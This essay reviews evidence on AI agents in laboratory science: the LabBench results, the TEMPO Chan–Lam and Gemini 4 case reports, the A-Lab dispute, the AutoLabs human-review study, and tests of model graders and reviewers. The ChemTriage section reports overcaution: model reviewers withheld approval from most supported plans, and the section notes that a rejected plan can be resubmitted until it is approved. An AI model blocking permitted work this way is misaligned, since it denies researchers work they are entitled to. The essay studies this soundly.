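Many laboratory decisions, unlike optimisations, have no number to improve. A researcher may have to choose between testing an explanation, repeating a doubtful measurement and moving on to another compound. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 such decisions, taken from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to a next step. Each answer was graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had concluded and decided.

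Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied, meeting 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. The other three met between 18% and 30%.

The agents were better at interpreting past results than at deciding what to do next. They passed 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something, such as what a measurement represented, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

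In one task, a compound that kills cells had strongly activated genes controlled by the protein NF-κB. The records did not show whether this activation killed the cells or merely coincided with their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a coincidence, Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

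They tried a one-sentence hint on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, and Astra then got all five right. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably use it. Similarly, Gogleva and colleagues found that models interpreted evidence much better when told what each explanation predicted. However, whoever wrote the hints knew the answers and therefore which evidence mattered, and an agent working without an expert would not get such a hint.

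*LabBench* comes from Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for customers and advertises this on the page that reports the results, so it benefits from evidence that agents need the tasks. The company also reworked tasks that were too easy for a model, which lowers the scores. Only 40 of the 406 criteria concern chemistry, specifically improving early drug candidates, and most of the rest concern cells and genes.

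Matching a laboratory's decision is also weak evidence that a choice was right. The laboratory may have picked an experiment because it already had the cells or a machine was free, and the benchmark does not compare the outcomes of the alternatives. Two good biologists might disagree about which of several sensible experiments to run first. Convenience and reasonable disagreement can't easily explain a score of zero, though. Five agents had 65 chances in total to match the laboratories on the 13 criteria, and picking at random from four sensible options would have produced about 16 matches. Either the agents' preferences differed systematically from the laboratories', or the criteria required more than choosing the same experiment.

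A second agent would not have helped much, because the agents often failed the same criteria. All five failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria (45%). If they had failed independently at their average rates, all five would have failed only about 15% of the criteria together. In another task, on choosing how to prepare DNA for sequencing, all five preferred a sample with a larger main peak and ignored a broad shoulder that indicated uncut DNA. The laboratory had chosen the sample without the shoulder.

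## Case reports from working laboratories

Researchers designed the tests and comparisons described so far to evaluate agents, so they could usually check the answers. In 2026, companies also reported projects in which an agent had helped find new chemistry. These projects are closer to the work a laboratory would want from an agent, but companies mostly publish the ones that went well. A project described as "near-autonomous" can also involve a good deal of human work, so it matters who chose the goal, proposed the idea, approved the plan, ran the experiments and confirmed the result.

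### An additive for the Chan–Lam coupling

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one announced that GPT-5.4 had found an additive that improves the Chan–Lam coupling. This reaction uses copper to join a boronic acid to a nitrogen atom. Drug chemists value it because it works under mild conditions, but it gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, which are useful in making many medicines. The nitrogen in a sulfonamide reacts weakly, and much of the boronic acid turns into an unwanted phenol before it can couple. Oxygen from the air usually oxidises the copper after each coupling so that it can catalyse another. The additive, TEMPO, is a stable, mild oxidant.

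OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) and an interview with Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, which appears in Buntz (2026), *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, describe who did what:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the goal | People, who asked for improvements to one of several important reactions |
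| Propose ideas | GPT-5.4, from prompts that suggested general strategies |
| Choose which ideas to test | GPT-5.4 ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four from the top of the list |
| Plan the reactions in detail | Maria, Molecule.one's own chemistry agent, with corrections by chemists |
| Run and measure the reactions | Maria's automated laboratory, with people helping to prepare supplies and reagents |
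| Plan the second round | GPT-5.4, after analysing the data from the first |
| Confirm the result | Chemists, who repeated 14 reactions by hand |
| Write the paper | People |

The work took three months, from the first prompt on March 4 until the companies shared the results with outside experts. Chemists reviewed it before the experiments and again before publication, two of the three points when they would normally check such work.

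Experiments in the automated laboratory supported three of the four proposals and disproved the other. Both the model and the chemists had filtered the proposals first, so this result doesn't show that three quarters of GPT-5.4's ideas are good. Even for ideas that pass both filters, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

### How TEMPO got into the plan

OpenAI also published a summary of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*. A rewritten summary is weaker evidence than a full trace, but this one marks where chemists intervened.

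GPT-5.4 started with greener solvents for coupling ordinary amines. It considered sulfonamides and set them aside, then came back to them and proposed adding boric acid and fluoride. The chemists told it to keep the sulfonamides and look for different reaction conditions. It then worked through nine plans involving ligands, copper salts, bases and oxidants.

TEMPO appeared in three of the nine plans, the first of which described it as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". The ninth plan compared six other oxidants and left TEMPO out. The chemists then asked the model to keep that plan's structure and polish the details. In the revision, the model dropped hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, another strong oxidant, as impractical and put TEMPO back in.

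The model's main hypothesis was that either of two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone, would help by oxidising the copper. When tested, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone lowered the yield substantially. This was not a strict test of the hypothesis, because the model had proposed using a tenth as much copper as the laboratory used. Still, the oxidant that worked was one the model had included mainly as a probe, rather than either of the two it was most confident in.

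Byrski gives a simpler account, in which GPT-5.4 hypothesized that mild oxidants like TEMPO would improve the yield. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026), Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, stays closer to the published reasoning. He writes that the model initially doubted that TEMPO would help and would probably have given it a low priority if the laboratory had been limited to fewer experiments. He calls the result "engineered serendipity". GPT-5.4 deserves credit for putting TEMPO on the list, but the screen was large enough to include an unlikely candidate.

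The experiment also differed a good deal from the model's last plan:

| | GPT-5.4's last plan | First round as run |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sulfonamide and boronic acid | 500 | 96 |
| Conditions tested on each pair | 10 | 53 |
| Copper atoms per 100 sulfonamide molecules | 1 in most conditions | 10 in the main comparison |
| Solvent in the condition with TEMPO | DMSO and water | DMA and diglyme in the best condition |
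| Volume of each reaction | 50 microlitres | 28.6 microlitres |

OpenAI describes the human corrections as slight. The largest was to avoid the solvent DMSO, which the chemists feared would react with the stronger oxidants. Maria generated the final grid of experiments and so may have made many of the other changes.

The DMSO correction probably prevented a silent error. If the solvent had used up the strong oxidants, they would have looked ineffective, but every reaction would still have returned a yield. GPT-5.4 had given the oxidation of DMSO as one reason for dropping hydrogen peroxide, yet it kept DMSO as the solvent for other strong oxidants. With different solvents, the laboratory could also test hydrogen peroxide.

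### What the 10,080 reactions measured

*TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, a preprint by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, reports two rounds of reactions run by Maria, with 5,088 in the first and 4,992 in the second. The first round compared ten oxidants. With the same amount of copper, TEMPO raised the average yield from 12.2% to 19.6%, while most of the others lowered it or made no significant difference. The comparison was slightly uneven because the team used the stronger oxidants at half the dose to protect the boronic acids. But most of these lowered the yield even at that dose, so a full dose would probably not have helped.

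The second round varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, among other things. Under the best conditions, the average yield was 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without TEMPO, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

Of the 96 pairs of starting materials, the number with yields above 30% rose from 15 to 36. OpenAI also states that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (seven of eight) and 83% of the sulfonamides (ten of twelve). Most of the 10,080 reactions were run to find the best conditions, and far fewer measured how well those conditions work.

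The best result among the 52 sets of conditions may be partly luck, but yields also generally rose with the dose of TEMPO at most copper levels, which luck does not easily explain. The effect therefore looks real but modest, since 60 of the 96 pairs still did not exceed 30%.

The yields are estimates. Software measured how much light each product absorbed and corrected for the absorption predicted by quantum-chemical calculations. If the prediction for a product was wrong, its estimated yield was wrong by the same factor with and without TEMPO. The relative improvement for each pair is therefore more trustworthy than the yield.

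### Repeats at the bench

Very small reactions can behave differently from larger ones, so chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand with more than 500 times as much material. TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight.

The first four pairs came from those with relatively high yields in the screen's TEMPO reactions, which favours TEMPO. But the reactions without TEMPO received four times as much copper, because that amount had worked best for them. The chemists used NMR to identify the products and measure the yields. Three yields rose, from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%, and the fourth fell from 49% to 42%.

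The other ten pairs are a better test of whether the effect extends to new molecules, because nine of the ten boronic acids had not been in the screen. TEMPO increased the amount of product in eight pairs, reduced it slightly in another, and cut it by more than three quarters in the last. It helped with all seven electron-poor boronic acids but only one of the three electron-rich ones.

A chemist could use this pattern to decide when to try TEMPO. An agent that had read only the headline result might recommend it for every coupling and make some of them much worse. The bench results also leave a lot of uncertainty, because even if the 14 pairs were a random sample, the true share that benefits could be anywhere from 49% to 95%.

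Everyone who wrote the preprint works for one of the two companies, and no independent laboratory had reproduced the result when OpenAI announced it. The protocols, conditions and bench results are public, so other chemists can try the reaction. But Byrski told Buntz that the company had no plan to release the raw data from the automated screen. Without that data, outsiders can't check whether Maria interpreted those 10,080 measurements correctly.

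### Whether the finding was new

Patrick Lam, one of the chemists this reaction is named after, and his colleagues had already tried TEMPO in an early study, where it only occasionally worked better than oxygen. Rzymkowski and colleagues found just two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative to develop such couplings. They claim to be the first to test it broadly and to show that it helps with primary sulfonamides.

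Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, and OpenAI reports that they supported the claim of novelty. The acknowledgments list four chemists who commented on the preprint, probably the same four, including Lam and Abigail Doyle. Doyle's group had run 3,904 reactions on the same problem and supplied the baseline conditions. Both chemists know the earlier work unusually well, but the companies chose who saw the result and when.

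In a Hacker News discussion of the announcement, *Using AI to improve a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), an anonymous commenter who claimed to be a former chemist compared the project to the robotic screening of the 1990s. The commenter said the only difference was that a trained chemist used to choose what to vary, which was not very hard. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Jastrzębski also gives the screen much of the credit. Still, if the choice was easy, it is odd that chemists largely ignored TEMPO for so long after Lam's group had tried it.

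Chemists have confirmed that TEMPO improves the yield, but not why. The model's plan would have taken a higher yield as a sign that TEMPO helps oxygen oxidise the copper. In the screen, TEMPO also reduced the breakdown of the boronic acid from 37.3% to 30.2% at the same level of copper, so Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that it may work by protecting the boronic acid. They call for further experiments.

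### A one-pot process found with Gemini 4

On November 30, 2026, Molecule.one announced a second project, this time with Google DeepMind. The company credits "Gemini 4 & Maria" with conceiving and validating a new chemical process in 31 days. The model version was Gemini 4 Argon, according to Fraga (2026), *Gemini e laboratório robótico descobrem nova reação química em apenas 31 dias*.

The process starts from amines and aldehydes, two very common kinds of building block. Reductive amination, a standard reaction, joins them through the amine's nitrogen atom. Nitrogen deletion then removes that atom and bonds the carbon atoms on either side to each other. Both steps take place in one pot, so chemists don't have to isolate the product of the first step.

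The plan covered 384 experiments. The first attempts failed and chemists made corrections, so people took part in this project as they had in the first. Early failures are normal in research and do little harm if the measurements reveal them, but they affect what the success means, because only one of many attempts has to work, as with pass@k. If each of 384 independent experiments had a 1% chance of working, there would be a 98% chance that at least one worked. An agent can therefore make a discovery even if most of its suggestions fail, provided that someone or something can reliably recognise the one that worked.

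The companies argue that the process is useful because most of its products do not appear in two large catalogues of compounds, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0 (*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, 2026). Suppliers compile such catalogues largely by using a computer to list what they could make from their building blocks with reactions they already know how to run. A process that forms a different kind of bond should produce molecules outside these catalogues, so the comparison supports the claim that the process can make new compounds. But the comparison counts only exact matches, so very similar molecules may already be on sale, and it can't show whether any of the new ones would make a good drug.

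The second success adds less evidence than one from another laboratory would have, because both projects used the same automated laboratory and the same agent, Maria, to plan and analyse experiments. If Maria misread a certain kind of measurement, it could have made the same error in both projects. Molecule.one also markets Maria to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the results.

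### The A-Lab dispute

In the Chan–Lam project, chemists checked the experiments that tested the model's ideas. In an earlier case, software did most of the checking at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Separate machine-learning programs proposed the recipes and interpreted the measurements, and no language-model agent ran the lab.

In November 2023, Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Researchers chose the targets from compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Programs trained partly on published syntheses suggested how to make them, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The laboratory then recorded each product's X-ray diffraction pattern, from which software inferred the compounds present.

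The software did this with Rietveld refinement, which calculates the X-ray pattern that a proposed crystal structure would produce, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit supports the structure, but another structure may fit just as well, and an experienced crystallographer would look for one.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the reported products was a new material. They judged automated Rietveld refinement unreliable. They also found that the predictions often left out disorder. Every element in the predicted crystals had its own positions, but in real crystals two similar metals often share positions at random. The disordered form is often a material that chemists already know.

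Ordered and disordered forms can have nearly the same strong X-ray peaks and differ mainly in weak ones. A program set to match the ordered form can therefore report a good match when the robot has made a known disordered one. Nothing signals the error, because the synthesis ran, the instrument worked and the reported compound was the one everyone hoped for. The same assumption of order affected many targets, so the error was systematic and the 41 reported successes were not 41 independent pieces of evidence.

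The A-Lab team replied that it had set out to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. *Nature* later published a correction. The critics disputed what the products were and whether they were new, much more than the robots' ability to carry out the syntheses. They could support their objections because the team had published its X-ray patterns and fits as well as a list of compounds and a success rate.

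### A hit that did not recognise its target

Biological experiments have a similar weakness when an agent chooses the next design from an automated measurement. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (2026) describes agents that work with laboratory robots in this way. The agents found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets, at concentrations of a few nanomoles per litre, but a control experiment during the wet-laboratory work showed that one apparent hit did not recognise its target.

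A binding test usually measures a signal, such as light from a label, that can have causes other than binding to the target. The molecule may stick to the surface that holds the target, or to proteins in general. The usual control is to repeat the test without the target, or with an unrelated protein in its place. If the signal remains, the molecule is not binding specifically to the target.

False hits matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 candidates bind the target, and that the test detects 95% of these but also gives a signal for 2% of the others. It finds 95 real hits and 198 false ones. An agent that accepted every hit would be wrong about two-thirds of them, even though the test is right for about 98% of candidates. If a control then removes 90% of the false hits and none of the real ones, about 83% of the remaining hits are real.

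In a closed loop, the agent would also use a false hit to design the next batch. Later molecules could give stronger signals because they stick better to the surface, so the agent would appear to be making progress while more cycles made the error worse. A control corrects the error without anyone reading the agent's reasoning, and software could require one for every hit.

### A wrong answer in drug research

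In September 2026, BioPharma Dive reported an error by an AI chemistry agent during a routine check of whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning one that affects the liver or bile ducts. According to Mukherjee (2026), *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, the error was small, but the agent kept going and based the next decision on the wrong answer. Mukherjee warns that such an error can influence which tools an agent calls, which evidence it uses and what it decides.

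Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent records a molecule as harmless to the liver when it is known to be harmful. The agent then has no reason to call a program that predicts liver toxicity. When it later finds a report of abnormal liver tests, it may attribute them to another drug the patients were taking. It then ranks the molecule above a safer one. Each later step is reasonable if the first answer is right, so a reviewer who checks the steps one at a time may approve all of them except the first.

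One mistaken assumption in the A-Lab affected many separate results, whereas in this example one mistaken fact affects a series of decisions about the same molecule. Repeating the later steps would not correct the error, because each repeat would start from the same mistaken fact. A chemist would have to trace the ranking back to the original answer and look it up again, which is possible only if the agent recorded where the answer came from.

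### Success rates and unpublished failures

One well-confirmed case is enough to show that something is possible. The repeat experiments at the bench are strong evidence that GPT-5.4, Maria and a group of chemists could together improve a difficult reaction. A case can also show how an error arises, often in more detail than a large test. But it can't show how often similar successes or errors would occur in another laboratory.

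The main obstacle is that companies and researchers seldom publish failed projects. If a share s of projects succeeds, and teams publish every success but only a share q of their failures, then the share of published projects that succeeded is

s / [s + (1 − s)q].

If 10% of projects succeed and teams publish all the successes but only 5% of the failures, 69% of the published projects will be successes. If they publish no failures, the figure will be 100%, whatever the true rate. The two Molecule.one projects are therefore compatible with either a high or a low success rate. Reports of errors have the opposite bias, because journalists have little reason to write about an agent that looked up a side effect correctly.

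Selection also happens within a project. A team can try several goals, models and prompts before it finds a combination that works, then describe only that one. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by reporting that one of its four proposals had failed. Laboratories could go further by registering each project before the first experiment, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and publishing the outcome whether or not the project succeeded.

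## Studies of review by people and by software

Chemists in the Chan–Lam project replaced an unsuitable solvent before it could spoil the screen. One correction is not enough to estimate what share of an agent's mistakes reviewers catch, or how many sound plans they delay. A few studies have examined these questions more closely, using reviewers that include a robotics engineer, a panel of chemists, and language models that check other models' work.

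### From a request to robot instructions

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a plain-English request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses chemicals into racks of vials and heats and stirs them. A supervisor agent talks to the user and passes parts of the job to five other agents. These agents clarify the request, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add operations such as heating, and write out the steps in a fixed format. The system then checks its own steps for mistakes. The user chooses settings such as the size of the pipette tips, and ordinary code translates the steps into a file for the robot. A person has to verify the steps before the robot runs them.

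The team wrote reference procedures for five experiments, from a set of calibration samples to a timed synthesis on two plates. They ran 20 configurations of the system ten times on each experiment. Nobody took part in these runs, and a script answered any question from the system by telling it to use its best judgment.

The main score for the steps is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's steps that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference steps that the agent included):

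F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best scores on the two-plate syntheses were above 0.89. In the preprint, also called *AutoLabs* (2025), the team described these scores as "near-expert procedural accuracy", but in the journal version they wrote only that the system approaches the expert's procedures on this benchmark.

The more cautious wording is better, because F1 treats all steps as equally important. One of the reference procedures has 21 steps. An agent that included 20 of them and added four unnecessary ones would score 0.89. An agent that left out four steps, such as heating and stirring, and added none would also score 0.89. The procedure with extra steps would probably work, but the one without heating might not. F1 also ignores quantities, so adding ten times too much of a reagent counts as a correct step.

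Panapitiya and colleagues therefore measured errors in the amounts separately. They took the root-mean-square difference between the amount of each chemical in each vial and the reference amount, then divided it by the range of the reference amounts. The best configuration had an average error of about 0.03, which is a typical error of 30 microlitres if the amounts range from 0 to 1,000 microlitres. That would hardly matter for a solvent, but it would for a catalyst solution if the vial needs only 100 microlitres.

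### Stronger reasoning and self-checks

The choice of model had the largest effect on the amounts. One request was for battery electrolytes containing up to 1% ethylene carbonate, which the robot had to dispense from a 1% stock solution. Reaching 0.4% in a 500-microlitre vial takes 2 microlitres of the pure compound, or 200 microlitres of the stock. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, treated the stock as pure. Adding 2 microlitres of stock would leave the vial with a hundredth of the intended amount, and the robot would give no warning because it could run either instruction.

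Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini reduced the error in amounts on this experiment by 82% with one agent and by 89% with several. The average reductions across experiments were 75% and 83%. But the configurations that used o3-mini throughout had a lower average F1 (0.80) than those that used it only to clarify the request (0.86), mainly because o3-mini split the addition of water into several steps. This wastes time but is chemically harmless, so the lower F1 does not mean the procedures were chemically worse.

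The team compared two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, a model looks for one type of mistake at a time, such as inconsistent units or the wrong plate. In an unguided check, o3-mini looks for any mistake, up to five times. Guided checks improved the steps. Unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than half for the other types of agent, but they also added unnecessary water steps.

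Some of the improvement from unguided checks probably came from using a better model for the review. When o3-mini reviewed a procedure written by GPT-4o, it could correct a calculation that it would have got right if it had written the procedure itself. A laboratory that already uses its best model to write the plan would probably gain less from having the same model check it.

### One expert and three non-experts

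Four people then tried the system, each on all five experiments. One was a systems engineer who knew the robot well, and the other three were data scientists or software engineers with little knowledge of chemical experiments.

The expert answered the system's questions and corrected any mistakes in the steps or calculations. This improved both scores on most of the experiments. In one case, AutoLabs left density out of its calculations and flagged the omission in a table. The expert noticed the flag and had the volumes recalculated, but thought a non-expert might have missed the flag.

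The expert missed other errors. AutoLabs omitted the stirring commands in one synthesis and did not assign caps and stirring speeds to the correct plates in another. In the timed synthesis, it set a stirring speed of zero and added an unnecessary delay.

Accounts differ on whether the expert caught a delay that disabled the timed experiment. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the expert missed it. Panapitiya and colleagues report in their case study that the expert found the delay that made the timers useless, and that AutoLabs removed it on request. They also list a superfluous delay among the errors the expert missed, but do not describe its effect. So the expert may have caught the delay that spoiled the timing and missed a less serious one.

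Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that a reviewer concentrating on the chemicals can easily overlook stirring and caps. A missing line is also harder to notice than a wrong one. The robot's software did not catch these errors either. All the procedures from the expert's sessions loaded, and all five experiments ran in a simulation mode that does not move the robot's arms. The team ran only the two simplest experiments on the real robot.

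They recommend that experts guide the strategy while software checks the details. The expert's results support using experts for strategy. Using software to check the details is more doubtful, because the errors that the expert missed had already passed the system's own checks. The unattended runs had similar gaps. They left out about half of the required steps for cooling to 25 °C when the request did not mention cooling, but hardly any when it did. A more detailed request may therefore prevent more of these errors than another review of the finished procedure.

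The system did worse with non-experts than it did unattended on the simple and moderately difficult experiments. The non-experts were told to answer its questions but not to correct its mistakes, so this does not show that they failed to notice errors. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that unclear answers from a non-expert were less useful than the model's own judgment. Human involvement can evidently make a result worse, but three non-experts and one expert are far too few to estimate how often.

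### Chemists and GPT-4 as graders of the same answers

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often use a language model to grade answers. An early study of ChemCrow by Bran and colleagues gave reason for caution about this practice. They gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, and asked four chemists and a separate copy of GPT-4 to judge the answers. They shuffled the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in a plainer style so that the chemists could not easily tell which system had produced them.

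The chemists rated ChemCrow's answers higher overall, while the GPT-4 grader gave higher scores to GPT-4's. The chemists rated plain GPT-4 higher only on easier tasks, such as a synthesis of paracetamol, which it could largely answer from memorized training data.

The most striking disagreement was over a route to Takemoto's catalyst, one of the compounds ChemCrow made on the robotic platform. ChemCrow proposed joining two starting materials in a single step. GPT-4 proposed a long route that did not lead to the catalyst and used unnecessary protecting groups, which shield part of a molecule during a reaction. The grader still gave GPT-4 the higher mark, partly because its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

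To find the flaw, a grader has to work out the structure after every step and compare the final one with the target. A grader that cannot do this can still recognise fluent writing, good organisation and the right technical terms, so it marks the answer on those qualities. It therefore favours long, confident answers, even when they are wrong.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the grader was told to judge only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was correct, while the chemists also rated the accuracy of the chemistry. The grader was also the same model that had written one of the answers, so it probably lacked the knowledge to find the mistakes. A stronger grader with chemical software might have agreed with the chemists.

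### Newer model graders

In recent results, how closely model graders agree with people depends greatly on what they have to judge. In *ChemOrch* (2025), model graders agreed with people up to 99.75% of the time on yes-or-no predictions of chemical properties. On open answers, the average correlation between model and human scores was about 0.80, which leaves over a third of the variation in the human scores unexplained.

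Grading is easier when the model can compare an answer with a source. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), a model checked data on the breakdown of PET plastic against the papers the data came from. Human reviewers examined 51 records that either the model or a rule-based program got right, but not both, and the model was right on 43. They also reviewed 120 corrections that the model proposed and rejected four. This success may not extend to new reactions that an agent proposes, because no paper reports their outcomes.

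*ChemExplain* (2026) reports that three models from different companies agreed closely with experts in judging 600 chemistry questions. They were judging qualities such as whether a question was clear and meaningful, not whether an answer to it was correct.

Graders are more reliable on averages than on single cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a grading model's scores with those of two experts on how well agents predicted the results of planned experiments. On individual traces, the grading model's correlations with the experts were 0.59 and 0.72, similar to the 0.65 between the two experts. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.92 when scores were averaged for each agent's base model. Such a grader can help a laboratory choose between base models, but neither it nor a single expert gives a dependable score for a single trace.

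A grader that works well on human writing may do worse on text from a model. The closest evidence comes from *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law in which GPT-5.4-mini met the standard for replacing an expert reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on solutions written by models. Agreement about whether the result was correct also fell, from a correlation of 0.76 to 0.62. The study had few reviewers, and law differs greatly from chemistry, but chemists should run the same comparison because a grader in an agent's workflow always grades text from a model.

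### Deciding whether a synthesis may start

*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as reviewers that decide whether a laboratory plan can go ahead with the materials and equipment available. It has 102 cases, three based on each of 34 publications. The three cases share a plan and differ in one laboratory record, which supports the plan, omits a fact it depends on, or contradicts it. The reviewer should approve the plan if the record supports it, escalate it to a person if the fact is missing, and reject it if the record contradicts it.

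For example, one plan calls for 120.5 millilitres of a magnesium reagent. If the label gives a concentration of 0.48 moles per litre, that volume contains the required 0.058 moles. At 0.20 moles per litre, it contains only 42% of that amount, so the reviewer should reject the plan. If the label gives no concentration, the reviewer should ask someone to measure it.

The team compared three methods, all using versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

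- A single model, the top version called Sol, read the whole case and made a decision.
- A committee called ChemConsensus had specialist agents for areas such as toxicology, fire safety and equipment. An arbiter weighed their reports, and a fixed rule turned the findings into a decision.
- ChemTriage had a cheaper model list every requirement and link it to a laboratory record. If an explicit requirement failed, the review stopped there. Otherwise, Sol usually reviewed the case again from the beginning.

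| | Single model | Committee | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed, out of 102 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| Supported plans approved | 5 of 32 | 15 of 29 | 13 of 34 |
| Plans with a missing fact escalated | 28 of 33 | 4 of 28 | 28 of 33 |
| Contradicted plans rejected | 26 of 33 | 22 of 29 | 30 of 33 |
| Unsafe approvals | 4 of 64 | 17 of 57 | 6 of 66 |
| Cost of all 102 requests | $20.99 | $186.94 | $16.09 |
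| Average time per request | 2.7 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

An unsafe approval here means approving a plan with a missing fact or a contradiction. The single model's figure covers only cases that ChemTriage also completed.

The single model escalated 85% of the plans with a missing fact, but it also escalated 81% of the supported plans, so its escalations were almost no help in identifying which plans had a problem. The committee approved more of the supported plans but rarely requested missing information, and it cost nearly 12 times as much as ChemTriage.

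ChemTriage had the best balance, with an average success rate of 71% across the three types of case, compared with 60% for the single model and 47% for the committee. Its advantage over the single model came mostly from approving more supported plans. It was not clearly safer, since it approved six of the 64 unsupported plans that both completed and the single model approved four, a difference that could easily be chance. Even ChemTriage withheld approval from 62% of the supported plans.

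### Why the model reviewers failed

Some errors came from treating the presence of equipment as evidence that it could do the job. One plan required a specific temperature and pressure, but the record confirmed only that a high-pressure vessel was available. ChemTriage and the committee approved the plan. In a development-set case, an early version of ChemTriage made the reverse mistake by requesting X-ray data on a product that nobody had made yet.

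When Zhang and colleagues asked about a single quantity, Sol was right in 60 of 64 cases and the cheaper model in 63, and both detected every missing value. But when the same quantities appeared in whole plans, the reviewers approved only 14% to 19% of the supported versions. They had more trouble deciding which unstated details should stop a run than reading the numbers. Some of their decisions to withhold approval may have been sensible. For example, one reviewer asked about the filling limit of a sealed glass vessel that would build up pressure when heated.

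The committee also discarded correct findings. In one case, the laboratory had allocated smaller amounts, a lower temperature and a shorter reaction time than the published method required. The arbiter recommended rejection, but a fixed rule discarded any objection that lacked the required kind of link to a record. With no objections left, the rule approved the plan by default, a problem that adding more specialists could not have fixed. Zhang and colleagues replayed the rule with the arbiter recommending approval, escalation and rejection in turn, and it approved the plan every time.

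The second review in ChemTriage contributed little to its accuracy. In the 37 cases sent for further review, it corrected five wrong decisions but made four correct ones wrong. It reduced unsafe approvals from eight to five but added two needless holds. The list of requirements seems to have mattered more. On 30 development cases, asking Sol to list the requirements raised its score from 25 to 29, and the cheaper model also scored 29 with the same instructions.

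Those development scores are probably too high, because the team used the same cases to design the method, and ChemTriage's accuracy fell from 97% to 71% on new cases. Sol and ChemTriage also made the same wrong decision on 18 of the 19 cases that both got wrong. This is unsurprising because ChemTriage uses Sol for its second review. A reviewer from another company might make different mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

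In a separate test with altered quantities, about 11% of cases received different decisions when the same request was made three times. A laboratory could therefore get a rejected plan approved by resubmitting it, unless its software keeps the strictest decision.

Language models helped to write the records in these cases, and a simple word-counting program could identify the right decision from the altered record alone in 92 of the 102. Real laboratory notes are messier and may contain fewer such clues. Chemists set the correct decisions, but the study did not measure how well other chemists would do on the same cases, so nobody knows whether a cautious human reviewer would hold up fewer than 62% of the supported plans.

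### Whether scientists notice the errors

Escalating a plan to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer checks it carefully. Reviewers may over-rely on the system, accepting its output with less scrutiny than its error rate justifies. They may also become fatigued and pay less attention to a plan after reading 40 good ones.

The AutoLabs sessions are direct evidence that an expert can miss errors, but they do not distinguish between these causes. The expert worked on only five procedures, knew this was a test and was told to make the result as accurate as possible. Someone who approves procedures every day might well be less attentive.

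Records of everyday use provide broader but less direct evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, including chemists, who used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same type of task, they did this more often when the request needed more expertise.

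Scientists may have checked some of the other two-thirds without telling ChatGPT, by comparing an answer with a paper or trying it at the bench. A follow-up can also be just a request for a different format. The study therefore measures how often scientists respond to an output, not whether they notice when it is wrong.

Researchers could run a better test by planting known errors in realistic plans and giving them to chemists who review such plans for a living. They could measure fatigue by varying the number of plans per session, and over-reliance on AI by telling some of the chemists that a colleague had written the plans. The results would provide the two detection rates needed to calculate how many errors remain after review.

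### The time available for checking

Even a careful reviewer can check only a limited number of results. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

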